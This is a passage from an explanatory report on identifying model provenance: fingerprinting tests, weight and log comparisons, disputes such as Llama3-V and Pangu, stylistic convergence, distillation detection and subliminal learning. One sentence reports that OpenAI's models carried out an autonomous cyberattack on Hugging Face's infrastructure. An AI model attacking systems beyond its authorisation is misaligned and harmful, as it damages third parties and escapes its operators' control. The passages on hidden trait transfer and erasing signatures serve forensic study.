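Zhang and colleagues also ran the rival methods on their own 770 pairs, where those methods did much worse than in their original papers. The AUC was 0.967 for Stemma, 0.556 for Nikolić and colleagues' test and 0.516 for LLMPrint. Much of the gap seems to come from formatting. Base models received plain prompts, but most suspects received the same prompts in a chat template, the hidden text that marks who is speaking and may add standing instructions. When every model received plain prompts, Nikolić and colleagues' test reached 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965.

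A matching format doesn't guarantee good results, though. When both models used chat templates, Nikolić and colleagues' test scored 0.722 and LLMPrint scored 0.615. Few commercial services let an outsider remove the template, so an examiner should measure error rates through the same kind of interface as the suspect model's. Zhang and colleagues advise against using Stemma as the sole basis for an accusation, even with the best of these results.

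### Naming several possible ancestors

A model can have several ancestors, either because it is a merger or because someone fine-tuned a model that was already fine-tuned. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) build a list of likely ancestors. Their method works with any measure of similarity that gives a score for each prompt, including Nikolić and colleagues' next-token agreement:

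1. Measure how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's on every prompt.
2. Take as the null hypothesis that all the candidates are equally far from the suspect on average, and find the closest one.
3. Shuffle the distances among the candidates 1,000 times, separately for each prompt, and count how often the closest candidate stands out at least as much as in the real data.
4. If this happens in no more than 5% of the shuffles, add the closest candidate to the list, remove it from the pool and repeat. Otherwise stop.

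Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the list will contain every true ancestor in the pool with at least 95% probability. In tests with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average.

The guarantee limits how often the method leaves out a true ancestor, so the method is suitable for choosing which models to examine more closely. It doesn't limit how often the method lists an unrelated model. Some unrelated models resemble the suspect more than others do, so with enough prompts the method may list one just because it shares training data with the suspect. Methods of this kind also can't find an ancestor if the suspect now resembles other models at least as closely.

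### What a positive result leaves open

The tests reject different hypotheses, so their positive results mean different things. Stemma produces a score without a formal null hypothesis, and so does TokenPrint when it compares a single pair.

| Test | Needed from A | Needed from B | Null hypothesis | Innocent explanation that remains | Ordinary changes that weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement | Replies | Replies | B agrees with A no more than with some control | Shared data or a poor choice of controls | Heavy fine-tuning, chat templates |
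| Palimpsestic, with queries | Training data and its order | Token probabilities or millions of replies | B is independent of A's training run | Separate training in the same order | Fine-tuning that badly damages the model |
| Palimpsestic, text only | Training data and its order; the version with fewer tokens also needs a late checkpoint | Hundreds of tokens or millions | The text is independent of A's training run | The author used A itself | Modest further training |
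| LLMPrint | Weights | 100 replies per prompt, or token probabilities | B matches A no better than unrelated models do | A close relative missing from the 13 comparison models | Damaging fine-tuning, chat templates |
| Stemma | Token scores | Replies | None; Zhang and colleagues measured error rates on known pairs | Both models descend from a third | Changes that stop B answering multiple-choice questions reliably |
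| TokenPrint | Most probable tokens | Most probable tokens | None for a single pair | Shared data | 4-bit compression, extensive retraining |
| Provenance set | Replies from every candidate | Replies | All remaining candidates are equally close to B | An unrelated candidate happens to be closer than the rest | Whatever weakens the similarity measure |

Most of these tests can't show which model came first. If A and B agree on 80% of prompts, B's developer could reply that A was built from B. Release dates often settle this, but they are less helpful if either company used its model privately for months before launch. The palimpsestic test indicates the order, because B can't carry traces of a training run that began after B was finished.

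## Could outputs prove that weights were stolen?

Outputs alone can't prove that anyone stole a model's weights. At best, they can show almost conclusively that a suspect model runs on the owner's weights, but they can't show how its operator got them.

### Licences, leaks and thefts

Licensed, leaked and stolen copies of a model all write in the same way. After the Miqu leak of 2024, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked the model. People who downloaded the leaked file without permission had the same weights as the customer who was allowed to use them.

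A close match may have nothing to do with theft. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared commercial services by how often they gave each possible one-token reply. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but the distance between its replies and those of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was 0.141. Services known to run the same model were typically 0.140 apart. The study makes no claim about intent, and since Qwen3-235B is open-weight, a correct match would raise questions about marketing rather than theft. The test also wrongly accepts some identity claims and wrongly rejects others, with both error rates at 7.3% when the threshold is set to make them equal.

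If a thief keeps the model private, the owner has no outputs to test. For example, a group that uses stolen weights only to write its own software may never publish any text the owner could examine.

### A signature in the token probabilities

Two models can share stylistic habits, but they are very unlikely to share the geometry of their final layers. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, show that a model's token probabilities always correspond to points on a particular surface, which differs from model to model. The surface arises as follows:

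1. Before choosing each token, the model represents the passage as a list of d numbers. In large models, d is in the thousands.
2. A normalisation layer scales the list to a fixed length, which places it on the surface of a sphere.
3. The final layer converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This stretches and rotates the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse.
4. The model converts the scores into probabilities. Anyone who has the probabilities can take their logarithms and subtract the average to recover the scores, apart from a constant that doesn't matter.

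The scores are W(γx̂ + β), where x̂ is the normalised list, γ and β rescale and shift its entries, and W contains the final layer's weights.

A toy model with two internal numbers and three tokens shows how the check works. Normalising the list (3, 4) gives (0.6, 0.8), because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Suppose the first token's score is twice the first number, the second token's score is the second number, and the third token's score is minus the sum of the other two. The scores are then 1.2, 0.8 and −2.0, and the probabilities are 58.4%, 39.2% and 2.4%. Whatever the passage, this model's scores satisfy:

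(s₁ ÷ 2)² + s₂² = 1

If another model returns probabilities of 48.8%, 48.8% and 2.4%, an examiner can work back to scores of 1, 1 and −2. Those scores make the left side of the equation 1.25, so the toy model can't have produced that output.

For a real model, the examiner needs W, γ and β from A, and the probabilities that the suspect assigned to every token in its vocabulary at a single step. The examiner doesn't need the prompt or the rest of A's weights, so an owner could let an independent expert run the check without handing over the whole model. Finlayson and colleagues tested outputs from four open-weight models. Each output was closer to the ellipse of the model that produced it than to any other model's ellipse, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final version of OLMo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

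The signature is also hard to forge. To fake outputs on A's ellipse, an outsider would, by any known method, first have to work out the ellipse from A's real outputs. That takes about d(d + 3) ÷ 2 outputs, or 8,394,752 for Llama 3 8B, where d is 4,096. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting enough outputs would have cost about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than $16 million for a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights. Fitting the ellipse takes time proportional to d⁶, so doubling d makes it 64 times slower. By a rough extrapolation, fitting the larger model's ellipse would take thousands of years. Finlayson and colleagues haven't ruled out a shortcut. An earlier kind of signature, used in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2024), depended only on the flat subspace that contains the ellipse, which an outsider can find from roughly d outputs.

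Anyone who can check the signature can also forge it, because both require the ellipse. An owner accusing a competitor could fabricate the incriminating probabilities, so an independent examiner should collect them directly from the suspect's service.

The main obstacle in practice is access to token probabilities, which few commercial services return and a thief has no reason to offer. A thief can also erase the signature by slightly altering the final layers. Fine-tuning that leaves those layers unchanged would preserve it, since the ellipse depends only on them. A match is therefore strong evidence that B uses A's final layers, but the lack of a match is almost no evidence that B is independent.

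A newer signature needs only the order in which a model ranks its tokens, not their probabilities. The final layer computes the scores for all tokens from a much smaller set of internal numbers, so any given model cannot produce most orders. In one small example with seven tokens and three internal numbers, only 352 of the 5,040 orders could occur. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) took 100 full rankings from a small Pythia model. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of them.

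They also prove that finding a final layer that fits a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. For both signatures, it is still an open question whether someone could fake individual outputs without finding such a layer. The rankings also have to be long. Telling OLMo 3 8B from its post-trained version took the top 2,481 tokens in order, but services that return token probabilities at all usually give 20 or fewer.

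Rankings can help when somebody posts files online and claims they are a company's secret weights. An examiner collects a few rankings from the company's official service and checks whether the posted final layer could produce them. If it could, whoever posted the files almost certainly had access to the real final layer. If not, the files may be fake or may come from a version the company has since replaced.

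This sensitivity to small changes can bring output evidence closer to proving theft. If a suspect model's outputs match a particular checkpoint that the owner never released, licensed or shared, a licence or an ordinary download can't explain the match. But the owner has to establish from its records that nobody outside the organisation had permission to use that checkpoint.

### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

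Shared knowledge can also link two models if only one developer should have been able to teach it. On 29 May 2024 a small team that included two Stanford undergraduates, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Chinese internet users soon noticed its similarity to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, according to China Daily (2024). Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest had developed that model and published its weights.

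The most distinctive evidence involved the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, texts written in ink on bamboo between 475 and 221 BC. MiniCPM's developers had scanned and annotated the slips to train their model to read them. Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* reports that Liu Zhiyuan, a member of the Tsinghua team, said they had never made this data public. Llama3-V could read the slips anyway, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM.

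As in the Stemma test, the shared mistakes are more informative than the correct answers, since two teams with their own photographs of the slips could both train a model to read them correctly. But this evidence can't distinguish copied weights from distillation, because somebody could have shown MiniCPM pictures of the slips and trained another model on its answers, including the wrong ones.

Evidence from the published files made direct copying more likely. Llama3-V had the same structure and configuration file as MiniCPM, according to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code*. In a complaint on MiniCPM's Hugging Face page, a user named pzc163 argued that Llama3-V's developers didn't seem to understand their own code. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* also says the differences between the two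 models' weights looked like random noise with an average near zero. That would fit a copy with a little noise added, but the differences between two separately trained models would also average about zero, so it is crucial to know how large the differences were.

Sharma and Garg apologised on 3 June, five days after the announcement, and withdrew the model. They said that a third member, Mustafa Aljadery, had written the code, and that they had mainly helped to promote it and had failed to check that it was original. Pandaily's *Stanford AI Project Authors Apologize for Plagiarizing Chinese Large Model* quotes them as taking "full responsibility". The apology settled the public dispute, although neither admitted to copying the model personally. MiniCPM's weights were free to download, so nobody had to steal them, and the team's wrongdoing was to present the work as its own.

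### Pangu and Qwen

A comparison of weights can also be disputed, particularly if it compares summaries of the weights instead of the weights themselves. Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. HonestAGI believed that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, converting it to this design and training it further.

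The group's paper, by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, examined the attention layers, which a model uses to relate each token to earlier ones. Each attention layer has four large matrices of weights, known as Q, K, V and O. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, which gives one number per layer and a curve across all the layers. They then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves:

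| Matrix | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Q | 0.867 |
| K | 0.928 |
| V | 0.939 |
| O | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most pairs among the twelve models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also found strong similarities between Qwen1.5-MoE and the smaller model that Alibaba had openly upcycled to make it.

But a correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it seems. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so models that differ in size and training can come close to Pangu's score. Twelve models are also too few to show how often unrelated models score above 0.9. Each curve has only as many points as the model has layers, and curves with a similar overall trend correlate strongly even if they have nothing else in common. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 5 have a correlation of 0.98. *Who Built This Model?*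 (2026) reports that a method it calls PDF, apparently the same one, gives high scores even to models with independent origins.

Critics of Huawei also pointed to a copyright notice in Pangu's code that named Alibaba's Qwen team (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that some basic components drew on open-source code and that it had marked the copyright as the licences required (quoted in Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). This is a reasonable explanation for the notice, since a developer can reuse another model's code without using its weights.

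The lab denied the main accusation, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025). Huawei could support that denial with dated checkpoints from early in Pangu's training. If Pangu started from random weights, its first checkpoints shouldn't resemble Qwen.

HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that people argued about the 0.927 figure for days before anyone showed it alongside scores for unrelated models, and that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. The accusation remains plausible but unproven. Qwen2.5-14B is open-weight, so proof that Pangu descended from it would show that Huawei had misdescribed Pangu's origins, not that it had broken into Alibaba's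 computers.

### Comparing weights, files and logs

Comparing individual weights gives much clearer results than comparing curves. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples weights from the same positions in two models and measures how closely they align, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. A version of Mistral 7B compressed to about 4 bits per weight scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The complete tool, which combines four kinds of comparison, identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in a test and raised no false alarms among 107 unrelated pairs, though the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3% given that number of pairs.

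Comparing the models' weights directly can also rule out a defence that outputs can't, namely that B learned A's habits through distillation. A student copies none of its teacher's weights, so if the defence were true, B's individual weights shouldn't align with A's.

Rival companies with closed models could let a court or an agreed expert compare their weights. Files seized from a suspect can allow a comparison even if the suspect never offered the model to anyone. If a seized file matches the owner's byte for byte, no statistical test is needed. File dates and folder names may also help show when the copy arrived and where it came from, though a suspect can alter them.

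Access logs can show which account copied the files, when, and to which machine, which neither outputs nor weights can reveal. The owner can then compare this record with its list of authorised users. Logs may also reveal an intrusion before any stolen model produces text. In July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its own infrastructure, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Detecting the attack did not require recognising a model by its writing.

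Logs can also fail to reveal a theft. An intruder may delete them or use an employee's password, and an employee with legitimate access can copy weights without triggering an alarm. If the logs show an authorised download and the same weights later turn up at a competitor, investigators still have to find out how the weights got there. They could at most learn from the competitor's outputs which version to look for.

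## Why do separately owned models come to write alike?

Two companies' models can write alike even if neither company copied the other's weights or trained on the other's replies. Most assistants answer many questions in similar ways. A resemblance is therefore evidence of distillation only if it goes beyond what web text, public datasets and common training methods would produce, and style alone can rarely show that.

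### Seven explanations for one resemblance

Suppose again that model B writes like model A. Each explanation below predicts a somewhat different pattern of similarity, and more than one can be true.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Can output style separate it from the others? |
|---|---|---|
| B's developer trained it on A's replies | B shares A's rare habits and is closer to A than to other models | Partly: it can favour A as the teacher, but can't show who collected the replies |
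| B learned from web pages that models had written | Many companies' models drift towards the most popular chatbots, and B's base version already shows the likeness | Partly, if the examiner can test the base version |
| A and B trained on the same public dataset | Every model trained on that dataset has the same habits | Yes, if the comparison includes other known users of the dataset |
| A and B bought data from the same supplier | The supplier's customers resemble each other on the tasks it covers | Hardly, because customer lists are usually secret |
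| A and B had similar preference training | They share broad tastes, such as a liking for lists, but not rare phrases | Partly, by ignoring traits that most assistants share |
| A and B descend from the same model | They share arbitrary quirks, though later training may have given them different styles | Rarely: tests for inherited quirks work better |
| B's teacher, C, was itself distilled from A | B resembles A, but resembles C more | Only if C is among the candidates |

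Models from companies that have no contact can pick up the same habit from public training data. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked the open model OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word, about 200 times at each stage of its training. The base version never chose "serendipity", but after fine-tuning on example replies, the model chose it 14% of the time, more than any other word. The fine-tuning data is public, and one part includes a simulated random-word tool that returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh shows only a correlation between the data and the model's choice, but any developer's model trained on the same data could end up favouring the same word.

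Evidence about common suppliers is much thinner. If one firm's contractors write example answers for several developers, the models could all learn the contractors' habits without any model being trained on another's outputs. An outsider unaware of the contracts could easily mistake this for distillation.

### How similar models already are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected replies from more than 70 models to 100 open-ended prompts. Using embeddings, they found that the average similarity between two different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and when asked to advertise phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". DeepSeek-V3 was slightly closer to Alibaba's Qwen-Max, at 0.82, so its similarity to GPT-4o is weak evidence on its own that DeepSeek copied OpenAI. Jiang and colleagues couldn't establish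 the cause, but suggested shared data pipelines or training data contaminated by other models' text.

The scores also overstate the convergence, because any two answers to the same question have a lot in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) looked at pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

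Parikh avoided embeddings by asking 105 models for one-word answers, eight times per question. Asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time, compared with 31% of people in an earlier survey of US students. Two models that each say "oak" 95% of the time will both say it in about 90% of comparisons (0.95 × 0.95), even if they have nothing to do with each other. Parikh therefore ignored matches on the most common answer to each question and weighted every other match by how rare the answer was:

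weight = −log₂(share of all models' answers)

A match on "oak" scores 0, a match on an answer with a 10% share scores 3.3, and a match on an answer with a 1% share scores 6.6. With this weighting, 56 of 93 models had a nearest neighbour from their own family, compared with about 43 expected from the models' general tendencies to give common or uncommon answers. But when Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs individually and allowed for those tendencies, no pair stood out. Rare answers can therefore show that families exist, but 96 one-word questions are too few to show that one particular model taught another.

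Tests of descent that rely on shared mistakes need the same caution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions both got wrong, and found that more accurate models tended to give the same wrong answer more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.87% of the time, although the paper identified no publicly stated link between them. Agreement that close may well have a hidden common cause, but it doesn't show what that cause is.

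### Pre-training, fine-tuning and preferences

Much of the convergence seems to begin in pre-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a base version of Llama on about 1,000 examples, including 30 that showed how to lay out a metaphor. None of the 30 was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, yet the model developed a favourite comparison for most of these subjects. When the researchers added one example calling time a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors. It learned the sandwich comparison only when the training data included five to seven copies of that example. Two developers who train separately on similar web pages could therefore end up with models that favour the same metaphors.

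Later training affects what models say and how they say it differently. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between replies from one model, between replies from different models, and between replies picked at random from all prompts:

N = (random − different models) ÷ (random − same model)

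N is 1 if different models' replies are as similar to each other as replies from a single model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random replies. N was 0.91 for overall meaning, but only (0.357 − 0.324) ÷ (0.357 − 0.068) = 0.11 for openings and 0.10 for closings. A match in openings and closings is therefore much more informative about provenance than a match in content.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues also tracked two open training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which start from different base models. Preference training reduced the distance in meaning between models from 0.252 to 0.172, but the openings and closings of their responses became less alike. This suggests that similar preference training can make models' content more alike without giving them the same verbal habits. But the Allen Institute for AI runs both pipelines, so some of the convergence may come from shared data.

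Trends over time also depend on what researchers measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the models had to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between different companies' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. Patel and colleagues say that distillation, shared data or common training techniques could have contributed. Qiu, Hu and colleagues also found that overall meaning had converged by 10% since 2024, but differences in closings had grown by 169%. General convergence is therefore a poor explanation if a new model's openings and closings suddenly match a rival's.

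### DeepSeek-R1 and the Copyleaks study

In March 2025, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan of Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, published a result that seemed to link DeepSeek to OpenAI. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, they trained three classifiers of different designs to assign English texts to Claude, Gemini, Llama or OpenAI's models. Their ensemble names a family only if all three classifiers agree. On 200,000 test texts from the four families, the classifiers disagreed on 1.06%. When they agreed, they were right 99.88% of the time, and the average false positive rate was 0.04%.

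The researchers then gave 13,000 prompts to four models from outside those families. The ensemble labelled 74.2% of DeepSeek-R1's texts as OpenAI's and reached no agreement on almost all the rest. It labelled 26% of the texts from Mistral's Mixtral as OpenAI's and 8.8% as Llama's. It reached no agreement on 99.3% of the texts from Microsoft's phi-4 or on any from xAI's Grok-1. Bitton and colleagues called the DeepSeek result "striking" but did not settle on a cause.

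The result is good evidence that R1 wrote more like OpenAI's models than like Claude, Gemini or Llama. The ensemble could abstain, as it did for phi-4 and Grok-1, so it wasn't forced to pick the closest family. But its false positive rate of 0.04% measures how often it confuses the four families it was trained on. Inferring distillation requires knowing how often the ensemble labels a model as OpenAI's when its developer never trained it on OpenAI's replies. Four unfamiliar models, some with undisclosed training data, are far too few to estimate that rate.

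Agreement among the three classifiers is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Individually, they mislabelled 0.62%, 0.39% and 0.98% of the other families' texts as OpenAI's. If their errors were independent, all three would do so about once in four million texts:

0.0062 × 0.0039 × 0.0098 ≈ 0.00000024

In the test, all three did so for 78 of 150,000 texts, about 2,000 times as often. Whatever makes a text look like OpenAI's to one classifier tends to mislead the others too.

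The phi-4 result suggests that the label can also miss distillation. Microsoft's technical report describes GPT-4 as phi-4's teacher, yet the ensemble labelled almost none of phi-4's texts as OpenAI's. The test set-up may have contributed to this result, since Bitton and colleagues ran phi-4 and Grok-1 on their own computers and the other two models through a commercial service. Grok-1 is also a base model, so it wouldn't be expected to write like an assistant.

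Several of the rival explanations fit R1 as well. ChatGPT was by far the most popular chatbot when DeepSeek was gathering data, so web pages and public datasets containing ChatGPT's replies could have made R1 write like it. This resemblance also complicates later comparisons, because a model trained only on R1's replies might appear to have been trained on OpenAI's if R1 wasn't among the candidates.

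A newer test used language models as the detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which was comparatively good at recognising early Kimi and Qwen models, attributed nearly every text by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by Qwen3.8 27B and Grok 4.7 to GPT. Two other detectors, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, also attributed almost all of the Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 texts to Claude, so the result isn't just due to a Claude model's bias towards naming Claude.

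A change in style between a company's releases is more informative than a resemblance at one moment, because the older releases show how its models used to write. Distillation would explain such a change better than a slow drift caused by web text. But adopting a new public dataset or supplier between releases could also produce a similar change, and a single label can't represent a model with two teachers.

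### Models that claim to be someone else's

Soon after DeepSeek-V3 appeared in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. One user got that answer in five of eight attempts, according to Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem*. A model has no inner knowledge of who made it, so the answer was not the confession many people took it for. The model predicts a plausible answer, and "ChatGPT" is plausible if its training data contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself by that name.

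*Who do LLMs self-identify as?*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong, asked 190 models short identity questions without a system prompt. About 60% gave a name other than their own at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. An earlier survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT in response to one prompt and DeepSeek in response to another. Neowin mentions that Google's Gemini Pro had claimed, also in Chinese, to be Baidu's Wenxin. Such answers don't prove distillation, because by that reasoning Anthropic would have distilled DeepSeek's model and Google would have distilled Baidu's.

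Suppose 60% of models that were never distilled call themselves by a wrong name at least once. Even if every distilled model did so, one wrong name would be only about 1.7 times as likely from a distilled model (1 ÷ 0.6). A particular rival's name is somewhat better evidence, since the 60% covers all wrong names. A model that consistently gives the same wrong name also needs more explanation than one that does so once in a hundred answers. The earlier survey reports that Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude after the user said only "hi", but the model could have learned even that from a public dataset.

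*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) nevertheless used slips of this kind to measure distillation. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave almost none. But base models slipped more often than their fine-tuned versions, which is the opposite of what one would expect if developers usually distil during fine-tuning. A simpler explanation is that base models pick up chatbots' names from the web and fine-tuning then teaches them their own names.

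A model that identifies itself correctly may still have been trained on a rival's replies. The developer can delete sentences that contain the rival's name from those replies and train the model to give its own name.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Deleting names and catchphrases may not remove everything that a student can learn from its teacher. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can acquire another's preferences from data that never mentions them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

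1. Tell a teacher model that it loves an animal, such as cats.
2. Ask it to continue thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without showing it the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student names the teacher's animal much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B.

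The teacher and student normally have to share a base model. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. The teacher's output on a number prompt then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J describes how each weight affects the output. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by:

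s = ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is:

s · d = η|Jd|²

This can't be negative, so whatever the prompt is about, the student moves either in the direction of the teacher's change or at right angles to it. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

Experiments mostly support this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers and OLMo students on numbers from Qwen teachers, testing three animals in each direction. In four of the six cases, the student named the animal less often than before training, and in the other two the increase was at most 1.3 percentage points. The condition isn't absolute, since *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a deliberate variant that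 works between different models.

Even with a shared base, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B but not in Llama 3.1. The effect appeared with LoRA updates of intermediate size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. For one Qwen student, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as training. It was 12.9% when the system prompt was removed.

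Subliminal learning therefore probably doesn't explain why two companies' models resemble each other if they began from different weights. It matters more when both companies build on the same open model, such as Qwen. One company could train its model on replies from the other's and filter out every recognisable phrase, and its model could still pick up a preference that nobody noticed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which masking a small set of tokens mostly prevented the transfer. Teachers with different traits would have disagreed on those tokens, so a developer would need some idea of the trait to find them. Even if a developer can show that it filtered its data, the teacher may still have influenced what remained.

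## How well can tests tell that a model was distilled from a particular teacher?

When a model's teacher is on a list of candidates, the best tests nearly always pick it out. They are less reliable at deciding whether any model on the list was the teacher, which is what an accuser has to show. Many of the tests also need something that outsiders often lack, such as the suspect model's token probabilities, a version of the model from before the alleged distillation, or the teacher's full reasoning.

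### Sentence patterns

The obvious approach is to check which candidate's writing most resembles the student's. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Who Taught You That?* They trained GPT-2 students to summarise articles, answer questions or follow instructions, using the outputs of one of five larger open models for each student. Guessing would have named the right teacher 20% of the time.

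Similarity of wording identified the teacher barely better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.52. On one set of science questions, a student of Llama 3 8B scored 0.54 for similarity to its real teacher and 0.56 for similarity to Llama 3 70B. Much of the overlap comes from the models doing the same task.

Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, did no better. Gemma had high perplexity on film-review summaries written by a student distilled from it, although one would expect a teacher to predict its own student's writing well.

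Part-of-speech templates, which are sequences of grammatical categories, worked better. For example, "The film follows a" and "The study tests a" both match the template determiner, noun, verb, determiner. Wadhwa and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by the 50 most common four-word templates in the teachers' writing. On the students' writing, the classifier identified the right teacher for between 51% and 71% of texts, depending on the task, and about 60% on average.

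A classifier using sequences of one to four words averaged about 54%, so grammar helped only a little. Learning which features separate the teachers seems to matter more than the choice between words and grammar. Raw similarity gives most weight to common features, a problem Burrows solved with z-scores.

These results are well above chance, but the classifier always had to choose one of the five teachers. Wadhwa and colleagues call the practical implications of such accuracies "a bit unclear".

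### Measuring what training changed

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. If the suspect learned from A's replies, A's writing should have become more predictable to it since then. The earlier version serves as the reference model. The test works as follows:

1. Send public prompts to every candidate teacher and keep the first 2,048 tokens of each reply.
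2. Calculate the suspect's loss on each reply, which is the average of −log p over the reply's tokens, where p is the probability that the suspect gives to each token. A low loss means that the suspect finds the reply predictable.
3. Calculate the reference model's loss on the same replies.
4. Subtract the suspect's loss from the reference model's loss to get a score for each reply.
5. Average each candidate's scores and name the candidate with the highest average.

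An invented case with two candidates shows why the subtraction matters.

| Candidate teacher | Reference model's loss | Suspect's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

After the training in question, the probability the suspect assigns to a typical token rose from 33% to about 45% for A's replies, but only from 52% to about 55% for B's. The score therefore points to A as the teacher. A test based on raw likelihood would point to B, because the suspect still assigns higher probabilities to B's replies. Those replies were already easy to predict before the training, perhaps because B writes in a plain and repetitive way.

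The examiner needs only text from the candidate teachers, but needs the suspect's probability for every token in a passage that another model wrote, including tokens the suspect would hardly ever choose. A service that returns only the five or twenty most likely tokens at each step of its own replies doesn't provide these probabilities. In practice, both the suspect and the reference usually have to be open-weight models.

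The reference model also has to come from the right stage of training. Rawat and colleagues tested several references for students built on the post-trained version of Llama 3.2 3B. When the teacher was OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, they always identified it if the reference was that same post-trained version or a post-trained relative, Llama 3.1 8B. They never identified it if the reference was a base model, probably because the score then also included the changes from Meta's own post-training.

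### Naming the teacher

In a controlled test, Rawat and colleagues trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models (the students) on replies from one of three teachers: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B or Llama 3.3 70B. They used two sets of mostly mathematical prompts, with about 1,000 replies for each student, and kept the 19 students that had improved at mathematics. The examiner then had to identify each student's teacher from among the three teachers and a Gemma model that had taught none of the students, without using any prompts from that student's training.

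The test identified the right teacher for all 19 students. Raw likelihood did so for only two, fewer than expected from guessing. Adjusting the likelihood for each text's compressibility raised the total to seven, but all seven were students of Llama, so always answering "Llama" would have done equally well.

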